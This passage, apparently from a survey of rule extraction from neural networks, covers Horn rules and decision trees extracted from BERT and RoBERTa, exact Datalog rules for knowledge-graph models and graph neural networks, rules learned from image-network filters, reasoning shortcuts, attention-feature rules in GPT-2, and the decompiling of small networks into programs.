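Blum and colleagues' version detects such cases and sets them aside. With exact equivalence queries, it always finds the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that the network satisfies, though this can take exponential time. For network A, the envelope is IF a AND b THEN fire, IF a AND c THEN fire, and IF b AND c THEN fire. These rules cannot express that A fires *only* if two inputs are on, because that requires rules such as IF fire THEN a OR b.

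In the experiments, the models had to choose the pronoun at the start of sentences such as "... was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer," which varied in period of birth, continent and occupation. Blum and colleagues chose ten occupations for which an earlier test had shown a clear gender bias. For a membership query, the program checked whether the model's pronoun matched a given gender. For an equivalence query, it tried random combinations. Blum and colleagues limited the number of equivalence queries to 50, 100 or 200 and repeated each experiment ten times.

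With 200 equivalence queries, five rules appeared in every run for all four models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. According to these rules, the models never choose "he" for a nurse, and never choose "she" for a priest, mathematician, footballer or banker. Some other rules were more specific, such as one found in all ten runs for BERT-large, that the model chooses "she" for a lawyer only if the sentence mentions Australia.

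The number of queries affected the results. With 100 equivalence queries, seven of ten runs on RoBERTa-large produced the rule that a singer is "he" only if born before 1875. The list of common rules for 200 queries does not include this rule, probably because the additional queries found exceptions.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* that these experiments provide no probabilistic guarantee, because of the limit on equivalence queries. Their program, TREPAC, extracts decision trees from the same four models with such a guarantee. It makes all its queries at the start and then grows a tree that fits the answers. The number of queries depends on the size of the tree and on how many of the answers it may get wrong, because a bad tree is more likely to fit by luck when there are more possible trees.

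Ozaki and colleagues require 90 percent confidence that the tree agrees with the model on at least 80 percent of sentences. For a tree with three tests, this takes 124 queries if the tree must fit every answer and 277 if it may miss ten. In practice, only trees with 18 tests fit every answer for all four models, and these take 321 queries.

The trees again showed that occupation mattered most, and "nurse" was the strongest sign of "she". Generating a set of answers took 1.5 to 9 minutes. A single run of the Horn program with 200 equivalence queries had taken 12 to 16 hours, though on a different computer and with a slightly different set of sentences.

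Sampling is unnecessary for problems this small. Ozaki and colleagues' template allows only 360 sentences, fewer than the 546 queries in their largest sample, so a program could query the model about every sentence and calculate the tree's fidelity exactly. The Horn experiments allowed 660 sentences, including those with unknown attributes, so a program could also have checked all their rules for exceptions.

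## Rules with variables from models of knowledge graphs

A program could check all 360 sentences in Ozaki and colleagues' template, but no program can check every possible input to a model that takes a knowledge graph, because a graph can contain any number of entities. Researchers have still proved that the rules extracted from some of these models are exact, meaning both sound and complete. They have also proved that exact rules, or even sound ones, cannot exist for other models.

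### Knowledge graphs and Datalog

A knowledge graph is a set of facts about entities. Some facts give an entity a property, such as city(New York), and others connect two entities by a relation, such as cityInCountry(New York, USA). Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, so researchers train models to predict the missing facts.

The rules in earlier sections mostly describe cases with a fixed list of features. Rules for knowledge graphs need variables, which can stand for any entity:

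IF hasOfficeInCity(x, z) AND cityInCountry(z, y) THEN hasOfficeInCountry(x, y).

This rule also covers companies and cities added to the graph later. Datalog is a language for such rules, and a Datalog program is a finite set of them. To apply a rule once, a computer finds every replacement of the variables with entities that makes all the conditions known facts, and adds the resulting conclusion for each one. From hasOfficeInCity(Uber, New York) and cityInCountry(New York, USA), the rule above gives hasOfficeInCountry(Uber, USA).

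T_R(D) stands for everything that a program R concludes from a set of facts D in one such step. Datalog systems usually repeat the step until it produces no new facts, a process called forward chaining. A proof tree can then trace any conclusion back to the original facts, as *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* (2026) points out.

A trained model M also turns D into a set of predicted facts, T_M(D). Soundness means that T_M(D) always contains T_R(D), and completeness means that T_R(D) always contains T_M(D).

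### How Neural-LP scores a chain

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural-LP, a model that learns rules whose conditions form a chain from x to y, like the rule about offices. It represents each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every entity. An entry is 1 if the graph contains that relation between the two entities, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrices for hasOfficeInCity and cityInCountry gives the number of cities that connect each company to each country.

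Neural-LP does not pick a single relation for each step of the chain. It gives every relation a weight, and the weights at each step add up to 1. The weight of a chain is the product of the weights along it. If hasOfficeInCity has a weight of 0.8 at its step and cityInCountry has 0.75 at the other, the chain has a weight of 0.6. (The product also includes weights for skipping steps, which allow chains of different lengths.) The score of a possible fact about x and y is

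score = the sum over all chains of (weight of the chain × number of matching paths from x to y)

This score changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient training can adjust them all at once. After training, Yang and colleagues' algorithm recovers rules by multiplying the weights along each possible chain and listing the product as the chain's confidence. A user can then keep only the chains whose confidence is above some cutoff.

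### Why one path and two paths differ

Suppose the chain about offices has a weight of 0.6, no other chain connects Uber to the USA, and the model predicts a fact when its score is above 1. If Uber has an office only in New York, there is one path and the score is 0.6, so the model predicts nothing. With a second office in Chicago, there are two paths, the score is 1.2, and the model predicts that Uber has an office in the USA.

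The extracted rule requires only one path, so it gives the conclusion even when New York is the only office. Including it therefore makes the set of rules unsound. But without it the set is incomplete, because no rule accounts for the prediction when there are two offices.

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, proved that no other Datalog program could solve this problem. Suppose a program reaches the right conclusion from the graph with both offices. Replace Chicago with New York in every fact, which merges the two paths into one. Every rule that applied before still applies, because a Datalog condition cannot require two variables to stand for different entities. The program therefore reaches the same conclusion from a single path, but the model does not. (If the program mentions Chicago by name, the same argument works with a city it does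 not mention.) So no procedure can extract an exactly equivalent Datalog program from every Neural-LP model.

Soundness is easier to guarantee because no weight is negative, so a chain whose own weight exceeds the model's threshold is enough for a prediction, whatever else is in the graph. Extracting only such chains gives sound rules, while a lower cutoff can let in unsound ones.

To find out how much these sound rules miss, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on 12 benchmarks from the knowledge graphs Freebase (general facts), NELL (facts collected from the web) and WordNet (relations between word meanings). The rules often derived less than 3 percent of the facts the model predicted on the Freebase and NELL benchmarks, and typically 5 to 30 percent on the WordNet benchmarks.

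The rules recover so little partly because chain weights are small. In these models, the weight of a chain is a product of seven numbers, and seven factors of 0.5 give 0.008. Few chains exceed the threshold alone, but many weak chains and repeated paths can exceed it together. A Datalog rule could require two different chains, but the extraction algorithm writes only one chain per rule.

Tena Cucala and colleagues then replaced the sums in the model with maximums. The resulting model, max-Neural-LP, scores a fact by the matching chain with the highest weight, however many paths there are. It predicts the fact exactly when some chain with a weight above the threshold matches, and the algorithm extracts these chains. The rules are therefore sound and complete for every graph.

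The change hardly reduced performance. On a test with equal numbers of true and false facts, max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than the original model on 11 of the 12 benchmarks and was 0.2 points lower on the other. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true facts that the model finds.) Accuracy fell on three benchmarks. The largest drop was from 46.0 to 17.0 percent, on a benchmark from WordNet where neither model was useful. A model that predicts nothing would have an accuracy of 50 percent there. The original model found only 0.3 percent of the true facts, and max-Neural-LP found 4.3 percent but also predicted many more false ones.

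### DRUM and rules that count

DRUM, a 2019 successor to Neural-LP, adds up the scores of several smaller models and can follow relations backward. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala et al., 2024) showed that it also counts paths, so some DRUM models have no exactly equivalent Datalog program. In the paper's example, the model predicts that Alice has flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. The usual extraction method again recovered few of the model's predictions (less than 7 percent).

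Wang and colleagues solved the problem in theory by extending Datalog with inequalities. The rule for Alice becomes

IF contact(x, z₁) AND diagnose(z₁, y) AND contact(x, z₂) AND diagnose(z₂, y) AND z₁ ≠ z₂ THEN diagnose(x, y).

Merging the two contacts makes the inequality false, so the argument about Chicago no longer applies. The rules also need to count only a limited number of paths. A chain with weight w exceeds a threshold β by itself once it has ⌊β/w⌋ + 1 paths, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a weight of 0.6 and a threshold of 1, this is two paths. A finite set of rules can therefore describe any DRUM model exactly.

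That set can be far too large to compute, because the algorithm must consider every combination of counts for all the chains. One of the WordNet benchmarks has nine relations, and each can run in two directions, so there are 18² = 324 chains of length two. If each chain could occur zero, one or two times, there would be 3³²⁴ combinations, a number with 155 digits.

Wang and colleagues offer two practical alternatives. The first extracts a rule for each prediction the model makes on a particular graph. These rules are sound for every graph but complete only for that graph, much like MACIE's justifications for single consultations. The second replaces all the model's sums with maximums. Simple chain rules describe the resulting model, MMDRUM, exactly. Both methods finished in under three minutes on every benchmark.

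MMDRUM can no longer combine evidence from two chains, as in "IF x was born in y AND x lives in y THEN x is a citizen of y". Its F1 score was within two points of DRUM's on seven of the eight Freebase and NELL benchmarks, but on the eighth it scored 31.9 to DRUM's 85.4. On the WordNet benchmarks it scored 6 to 14 points lower than DRUM. SMDRUM, which still adds up the smaller models but takes maximums inside them, mostly scored between the two. Extracting all of SMDRUM's rules is still slow.

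On a data set about families, the highest-scoring rule from MMDRUM was

IF brother(x, z) AND brother(z, y) THEN brother(x, y).

The rule allows x and y to be the same person, so if Tom and Sam are brothers, it implies that Tom is his own brother. Because the rule is sound, the model must predict this too, so the rule reveals a mistake in the model.

### Networks in which new facts never cancel a prediction

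Graph neural networks keep a list of numbers for each entity instead of building chains explicitly. At first, the list records the entity's known properties. Each layer then computes new numbers for an entity from its own numbers and those of its neighbors, with separate weights for each relation. The layer may add the neighbors' numbers, take the largest, or average them. Each number, or channel, in the last layer stands for a property, which the network predicts if the number reaches a threshold. Several of the studies below also predict relations by giving a node to each pair of entities that occur together in a fact, so that a relation becomes a property of the pair.

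Datalog is monotonic, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove any. A graph network with negative weights may not be monotonic, because a new neighbor can lower a score. Researchers therefore studied monotonic graph networks, which have no negative weights and combine the values from a node's neighbors by adding them or taking the largest. In these networks, new facts can only raise scores or leave them unchanged.

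Rules are easy to check because adding facts to a graph cannot lower the network's score for a conclusion. To check the rule IF P(x, y) AND U(x) THEN Q(x, y), it is enough to run the network on two small graphs that contain only the conditions, one in which x and y are different entities and one in which they are the same. If the network predicts the conclusion in both, the rule is sound for every graph, because any graph that satisfies the conditions consists of one of these two and possibly some additional facts. This shortcut doesn't work for ordinary feedforward networks, where proving a rule can take exponentially long.

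Monotonic networks that take the largest of the neighbors' values are exactly equivalent to Datalog programs with tree-like rules, whose conditions branch outward from an entity without looping back. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) extended this result to networks that add the values. The rules for these networks need inequalities, as DRUM's do, because a sum depends on how many neighbors an entity has.

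### R-GCN and unbounded channels

Many popular networks allow negative weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) examined one of the best known, R-GCN. They created training data by adding the consequences of known rules, such as IF R(x, y) THEN S(x, y), to WordNet and Freebase. On one data set, where most of the correct answers followed from simple rules of this form, R-GCN reached 99.66 percent accuracy. But none of the R-GCNs they trained in the standard way, including this one, had any sound Datalog rules.

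A small calculation shows how to prove, without testing every rule, that no rule for a property always agrees with the network. Suppose an entity's final score for the property includes −0.1 times a hidden number computed for each neighbor, and that number includes 2 for each of the neighbor's own neighbors with property U. For any rule that concludes that x has the property, we can build a graph from the rule's conditions, connect x to a new entity b, and connect b to many new entities that have property U. If b has no other effect on x, each of these entities lowers x's score by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the score was 5 above the threshold, 26 of these entities bring it below the threshold. The rule's conditions still hold, so the rule still concludes that x has the property, but the network no longer predicts it.

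Morris and colleagues call an output channel unbounded if some sequence of relations can lower its score without limit in this way. One such sequence rules out every Datalog rule for that channel. They tried 1,000 random combinations of relations and starting properties for each network, and in R-GCN these proved every output channel unbounded.

The proof does not show that the rules fail on realistic graphs. A graph in which dozens of new entities surround one neighbor may look nothing like WordNet, and an unsound rule could still agree with the network on every ordinary case. The proof also assumes that the network sums the contributions of neighbors, whereas R-GCN is often used with averages, which limit the effect that a large number of neighbors can have.

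### The price of sound rules

Setting all negative weights to zero during training makes R-GCN monotonic. On the three WordNet data sets built only from ordinary rules, 98 to 100 percent of those rules were then sound for the network, compared with 52 to 91 percent on the three from Freebase. Test accuracy was higher than the unrestricted network's on five of the six data sets and 0.12 points lower on the sixth.

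The results were different when some of the answers came from rules with exceptions, such as IF R(x, y) AND there is no z with S(y, z) THEN T(x, y). A monotonic network cannot learn this rule, because adding a fact about S should cancel the conclusion. Morris and colleagues therefore also tried a gentler restriction that leaves large weights alone, including negative ones. After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to zero, using the lowest cutoff that made more than a chosen share of the output channels monotonic. On one mixed data set from WordNet, the results were:

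| Training | Accuracy | Original rules that are sound | Sound rules with one or two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 89.0% | 0% | 0 |
| More than 0% of channels monotonic | 79.5% | 0% | 518 |
| More than 25% monotonic | 71.1% | 8% | 957 |
| More than 50% monotonic | 69.6% | 30% | 3,625 |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% | 3,073 |

The second column of percentages leaves out the original rules with exceptions, which Datalog cannot express. Accuracy had already dropped by almost ten points before any of the original rules became sound. But this trade-off depends on the data. On three standard benchmarks without artificial rules, the network with no negative weights had test accuracy 1 to 32 points higher than the unrestricted one.

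### Scoring any pair of entities

The networks in that study could predict a relation only between two entities that already occurred together in a fact. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) removed this limit with scoring functions, which rate a possible relation between any two entities using the final numbers the network computes for each. One such function, RESCAL, multiplies each number of one entity by each number of the other, weights the products, and adds them up. It is monotonic if its weights are not negative. TransE, which measures a distance between the two lists of numbers, cannot be made monotonic, because raising one number can either increase or reduce the distance.

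With monotonic scoring functions, networks that take the largest number again have exact Datalog programs. Networks that add the numbers also have exact programs for some of these functions, including RESCAL. Accuracy usually fell by about five points on data with artificial rules but often rose on standard benchmarks. On one benchmark from Freebase, the accuracy of the network with RESCAL rose from 58.8 to 91.0 percent.

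The number of sound rules is a poor measure of whether a network has learned anything sensible. On a NELL benchmark, a monotonic network with the NAM scoring function had 970 sound rules with one condition, out of 980 possible, because it predicted nearly everything. It found every true fact in the test, but almost half of its predictions were wrong.

The exact programs also show a limit on what these networks can represent. For example, the rule IF brother(x, z) AND parent(z, y) THEN uncle(x, y) requires the same person z to connect x and y. The network can't check this because it computes the numbers for x and y separately. For networks that take the largest number, Morris and colleagues' result implies that this rule can be sound only if a more general one is, such as IF brother(x, z₁) AND parent(z₂, y) THEN uncle(x, y), which makes anyone's brother the uncle of everyone who has a parent.

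### Networks that average

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks that average the values of an entity's neighbors and have no negative weights. Adding facts can still remove a prediction in these networks, because new neighbors can lower the average. If an entity's only neighbor has a property, the average is 1, and adding 99 neighbors without the property lowers it to 0.01. Some of these networks predict that an entity has a property exactly when at least half of its neighbors have it. First-order logic cannot express this condition, even though it is much more expressive than single Datalog rules.

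Dilution limits sound rules to very simple ones. Morris and Horrocks proved this for a broad class of monotonic rules, whose conditions concern an entity's properties and how many neighbors of a certain kind it has. If such a rule is sound, all its conclusions also follow from simpler sound rules, which mention only the entity's own properties and whether it has any neighbor through a given relation. For example, a rule about people who advise a graduate student can be sound only if its conclusion also follows without the condition that the person advised is a graduate student.

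When no simple rule covers a prediction, Morris and Horrocks explain it with a rule that describes the entity's whole neighborhood and limits the number of neighbors to prevent dilution. Such a rule is always sound, but on LUBM, a data set about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Simple rules were enough for all but about 22 of the 1,990 correct predictions on LUBM.

Some of the simple rules were absurd. The networks had an accuracy of 91.5 percent on LUBM, but on average two of their sound rules had no conditions. One such rule was that everything is a publication, which Morris and Horrocks attribute to publications having no incoming relations in the data. Another rule was that anyone who advises someone is an assistant professor. This was a sound explanation of a network's correct prediction that someone was an assistant professor, but it is false of universities.

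High accuracy did not ensure that the rules used to build a data set were sound for the network. On a WordNet data set built from symmetry rules, IF R(x, y) THEN R(y, x), networks without negative weights reached 100 percent test accuracy whether they added or averaged their neighbors. All of the symmetry rules were sound for the networks that added, but the networks that averaged had a mean of less than one sound rule each among all the monotonic rules that Morris and Horrocks checked.

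## Rules from image networks and language models

Unlike pixels, the conditions in rules about knowledge graphs, such as cityInCountry(z, y), have a meaning from the start. A rule like IF pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.6 THEN bedroom is useless to a reader, and it fails as soon as the camera moves slightly. Words are easier to read than pixels, but their effect depends on the words around them. A method for image networks or language models therefore first has to find something inside the network that can serve as a condition, and then work out what it stands for.

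### Turning filters into conditions

Convolutional networks process images with filters, small grids of weights that the network moves across the picture. Each filter produces a map of how strongly each region matches it. Filters in the last such layer often respond to whole objects, such as beds. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, used these filters as conditions. Their method has four steps:

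1. Run the training images through the network and record the overall strength of each filter's map for each image.
2. Choose a threshold for each filter: 0.6 times its mean strength plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. A filter with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 counts as on above 8.8.
3. Give the table of on/off values to FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns rules with exceptions, such as IF bird AND NOT penguin THEN flies. It first looks for conditions that cover many images of a class, and then learns exceptions for the images that these conditions wrongly include.
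4. Replace everything after the last filters with the rules. The first rule that applies decides the class.

A raw rule might be "IF filter 54 is on AND filter 3 is off AND exception 1 does not apply THEN class 2."

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on photographs of rooms and roads and on German traffic signs. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages:

| Images | Classes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions in all rules |
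|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 2 | 97 | 92 | 93 | 28 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 3 | 94 | 84 | 85 | 49 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 3 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 3 | 89 | 79 | 83 | 60 |
| Five kinds of room | 5 | 85 | 64 | 67 | 131 |
| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 70 | 42 | 46 | 131 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98 | 75 | 75 | 418 |

With ten kinds of room, the rules give a different answer from the network more than half the time. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the on/off step, which loses more information when more filters matter. A filter with a threshold of 8.8 counts as off whether its value is 8.7 or 0, which is Craven's objection about graded units. For the ten rooms, Padalkar and colleagues also learned the rules from only the tenth of the images in each class on which the network was most confident.

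Training the network to tie each class to a few strongly active filters reduced the average number of conditions from 120 to 36 and raised average fidelity from 78 to 80 percent. But the rules then describe a network trained to make rule extraction easier.

### Rules as the last layer

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them, so they have no filters that each respond to one kind of object. Padalkar and Gupta (2025) address this in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* with a system called NeSyViT, which replaces the transformer's final layer with 128 new units. Training pushes each unit's output toward 0 or 1, keeps most units off, and makes images of the same class produce similar patterns. NeSyViT then rounds the outputs and passes them to FOLD-SE-M.

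The rules are much shorter than NeSyFOLD's. Classifying ten kinds of room takes about ten rules with 14 conditions in total, and classifying 43 traffic signs takes 43 rules with 51 conditions. Accuracy averaged 98 percent over the same seven data sets, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary vision transformer. The largest gain was on the ten rooms, from 76 to 94 percent. The two models differed in their training as well as their final layers, so the gain may come from the training rather than the rules.

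Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity. NeSyViT uses the rules to make its final decision, so there is no separate network output to compare them with. Like NeSyViT, MYCIN ran on the rules it printed, but the conditions in its rules were facts that a physician typed in. NeSyViT's conditions come from 12 layers of attention that the rules do not describe.

### Naming the conditions

"Unit 106 is on" is not an explanation until we know what that filter responds to. To name a filter, the NeSyFOLD program takes the ten images that activate it most and keeps only the regions where the filter responds. People have marked which pixels in these images belong to which object, so the program can calculate each object's share of the remaining area. It names the filter after the object with the largest share, along with any other object whose share is within a set margin of the largest. If cabinets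 have a share of 0.5, a door 0.4 and a drawer 0.1, and the margin is 0.1, the filter's name is "cabinets1_door1".

Padalkar and colleagues checked the names on test images that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a name as right if at least one of its objects was visible where the filter responded. Wider margins gave better results, but this is partly because a longer name has more chances to be right, even though a name that lists six objects would explain little about the filter.

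Names were less reliable for the vision transformer. For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, NeSyViT produced three rules, which it tries in order:

- IF bed THEN bedroom.
- IF NOT "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" THEN bathroom.
- IF refrigerator THEN kitchen.

These rules are right 99 percent of the time. The second rule makes sense only because the first has already removed the bedrooms. It would classify a garage as a bathroom if the garage activated neither of the first two units. Padalkar and Gupta found that the "bed" unit does respond to beds, but that the other two respond to mixtures of things. A reader who takes the units' names literally would misunderstand how the system recognizes a kitchen.

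Another approach leaves the naming to a language model. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, learn rules from unlabelled images by clustering similar objects. Where the data defines no relations between objects, the rules contain placeholders. A language model that can process images then describes what each placeholder means, based on the objects that the rule's variables stand for. This saves people from marking pixels, but it adds another model whose descriptions need checking.

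### Reasoning shortcuts

Names can also be wrong when people write the rules and choose the names in advance. In many systems that combine neural networks with logic, a network recognizes concepts in an image and fixed rules derive the answer from them. The training data often labels only the final answers, so the network is not directly taught what each concept means. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gives accurate answers that obey the rules although its concepts do not mean what their names suggest.

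In one example, a network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. If the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right.

More data would solve this problem, but not every problem like it. Suppose a self-driving car has the rule IF pedestrian OR red light THEN stop. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops in exactly the right cases, even when the training data covers every combination of the two. However, the system's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be that there was a red light. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then not stop for people in the road.

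Neither accuracy nor fidelity reveals a shortcut, since the system's answers are correct and the rules are the ones it really uses. Finding one requires comparing the concepts with the images or analyzing the rules themselves. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) analyzes the rules by listing every assignment of meanings they allow. In its first example, a network has four outputs that should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and likewise the middle two. If each output must stand for a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the rules, but only one is intended.

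Labels for a few concepts can remove the ambiguity. In this example, fixing the second output as 1 leaves two assignments, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves only the right one. Takemura and colleagues say that fixing the second output alone leaves four, which is correct only if outputs may share a digit. Their program can add such constraints until no shortcut remains. They also proved that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set.

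In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), the network is trained to satisfy the rules and, during training, also compares new images with a handful of labeled examples. This substantially improved the concepts on several tasks, including one with real driving scenes.

### Features of a language model

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update. As in most networks, one number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so single numbers make poor conditions for rules.

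A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list of numbers as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, multiplied by an activation that is zero or positive. Training makes the sum match the original list as closely as possible while keeping most activations at zero. There can be far more features than numbers in the list, so a feature can specialize, for example in Canadian cities.

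Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, consider this subjective and often incomplete. They instead used the model's weights to derive rules for when a feature becomes active.

Friedman and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token an attention weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) points out that attention weights alone do not show what information moves or whether the answer depends on it. Friedman and colleagues therefore use two scores.

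The value score measures how much a feature k of an earlier token raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to that token:

value score(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here dₖ is the direction of feature k, u is the direction of the output feature, and W_V is one of the head's weight matrices. The attention score measures how strongly a feature q of the current token draws attention to feature k:

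attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ

The head calculates the attention weights by multiplying each attention score by the activations of its two features, adding up the products for each earlier token, and applying the exponential function to each sum. It then divides each result by their total so that the weights add up to 1. The output feature's activation is the attention-weighted sum of the value scores, each multiplied by its feature's activation. If this sum is negative, the activation is zero.

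### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

If the value score for a token k and its attention score with a token q are both high, the result is a skip-gram rule: IF k appears earlier AND q is the current token THEN the output feature is active. For example, one first-layer feature becomes active at "then" if the text contains an earlier "If". The value score for "If" is 0.139, and its attention score with "then" is 0.132.

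An absence rule arises when another feature draws the attention away. A feature that normally becomes active at "com" in a web address depends on the earlier "://". The word "twitter" suppresses it:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

Suppose every feature involved has an activation of 5 and no other tokens receive attention. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://", and the output is 5 × 0.119, or about 0.60. With "twitter", the attention weights are proportional to e^(25 × 0.079) = 7.2 for "://" and e^(25 × 0.097) = 11.3 for "twitter", so "://" gets only 39 percent of the attention and the output falls to about 0.21. A second "twitter" lowers it to about 0.12. Almost all of the drop comes from lost attention, since the value score of "twitter" is close to zero.

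A person who read only the most activating texts would probably conclude that the feature marks the ends of web addresses, and would miss the exception. The calculation also shows that "twitter" weakens the feature without switching it off, so "absence" is a matter of degree.

Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. Counting can also result from competition between tokens that promote a feature and tokens that suppress it, where the more frequent kind determines whether the feature is active. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of counting rules and did not extract them automatically.

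### How well the attention rules fit

The autoencoder for the inputs has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs of k and q. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 features k with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 features q with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by each pair's measured effect on the output in sample texts. Ranking by measured effect found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but gave more false alarms.

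The rules were tested on 100 output features from every head. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well.

The test was fairly easy, however, because the positive cases were the texts that activated the feature most and the negative cases were random texts that did not activate it at all. Random texts are rarely near misses, so a rule that is too broad can still score well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this. Like Trepan's fidelity, the fit depends on which cases are in the sample.

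Friedman and colleagues give two figures for the share of first-layer features that have absence rules, more than a fourth in the abstract and more than a third in the introduction. Across all layers, a majority of features have them, and a chart in the appendix shows the share increasing toward the higher layers. These figures come from searching the weights for a possible distractor, such as "twitter". Distractors were less common in actual texts, where between 5 and 25 percent of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained one. Friedman and colleagues also inserted one to four copies of a distractor into texts that activated a first-layer feature. The feature became less active with each added copy, which is better evidence than a correlation.

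First-layer rules can refer directly to words, but the conditions in higher-layer rules are features from earlier layers, which a reader has to understand first. The rules also leave out the feedforward layers between the attention layers. The number of rules is another obstacle. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features for each head. If every feature needed 100 rules, the attention heads alone would need more than 29 million. The rules are therefore more useful for answering a question about one feature than for describing the whole model.

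### Recovering a program from a recurrent network

Researchers have extracted whole programs from small networks that perform a single well-defined task. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a method that turns a recurrent network into Python code. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes, groups the network's states into clusters, and looks for short formulas that describe how one state leads to the next.

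One network learned to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time. Its states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits: the output digit and the carry. The program it recovered uses two formulas, where s and t are the current digits:

- new output = 1 if an odd number of carry, s and t are 1, and otherwise 0
- new carry = 1 if carry + s + t is greater than 1, and otherwise 0

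The second formula is "at least two of three", the function that networks A and B compute. There is good reason to think that this step is real and not just a convenient description of the network. The state is the network's only memory from one digit to the next, so the carry has to pass through it, and MIPS found the carry there.

The weights do not completely determine the form of the program. For a network that adds the last five numbers, MIPS at first produced code full of constants such as 198 and 483. After simplifying the weights, it produced code that stores five numbers and adds them. The two programs give the same answers, and the networks they describe differ only in the coordinates they use for their states.

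MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023 that was given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so every failure occurred in the extraction. In some cases the clusters were noisy, and a few wrong entries in a table of states kept MIPS from finding a formula. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, as it did when it had to find the most frequent number in a list.

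Michaud and colleagues also proved that the recovered addition program is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof applies to the network only as long as the network's states stay in the four clusters.

### Decompiling transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover programs from small transformers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, designed the RASP programming language in 2021. Its operations correspond to a transformer's: they select earlier positions, combine information from them, and transform the result at each position. Huang and colleagues use their own version, D-RASP, whose variables refer to tokens and positions instead of unlabeled lists of numbers.

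The first step is an exact translation. Huang and colleagues proved that a transformer of the GPT-2 type has a D-RASP program with the same output for every input, provided that its normalization steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, can be replaced by linear ones. The program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network, so it grows exponentially with the number of layers. With four attention heads per layer, the two initial variables (token and position) become 11 after the first layer, 56 after the second and 281 after the third. Like the fuzzy rules of Benítez and colleagues, the exact translation is too complicated to read.

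The second step shortens the program. It removes connections or replaces them with constants, and keeps the changes that barely affect the output. It also tries to replace learned matrices with simple operations from a library, such as checking whether the earlier token is the same as the current one. Huang and colleagues accept the result if, on at least 90 percent of inputs, it predicts the same token as the transformer at every position the transformer was trained on.

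One recovered program finds the most common token in a string. It calculates each token's share of the string and chooses the token with the largest share. For "a b a a b", the shares are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, so it chooses a. Other programs copy a string by looking up what followed the current token earlier, or count open brackets.

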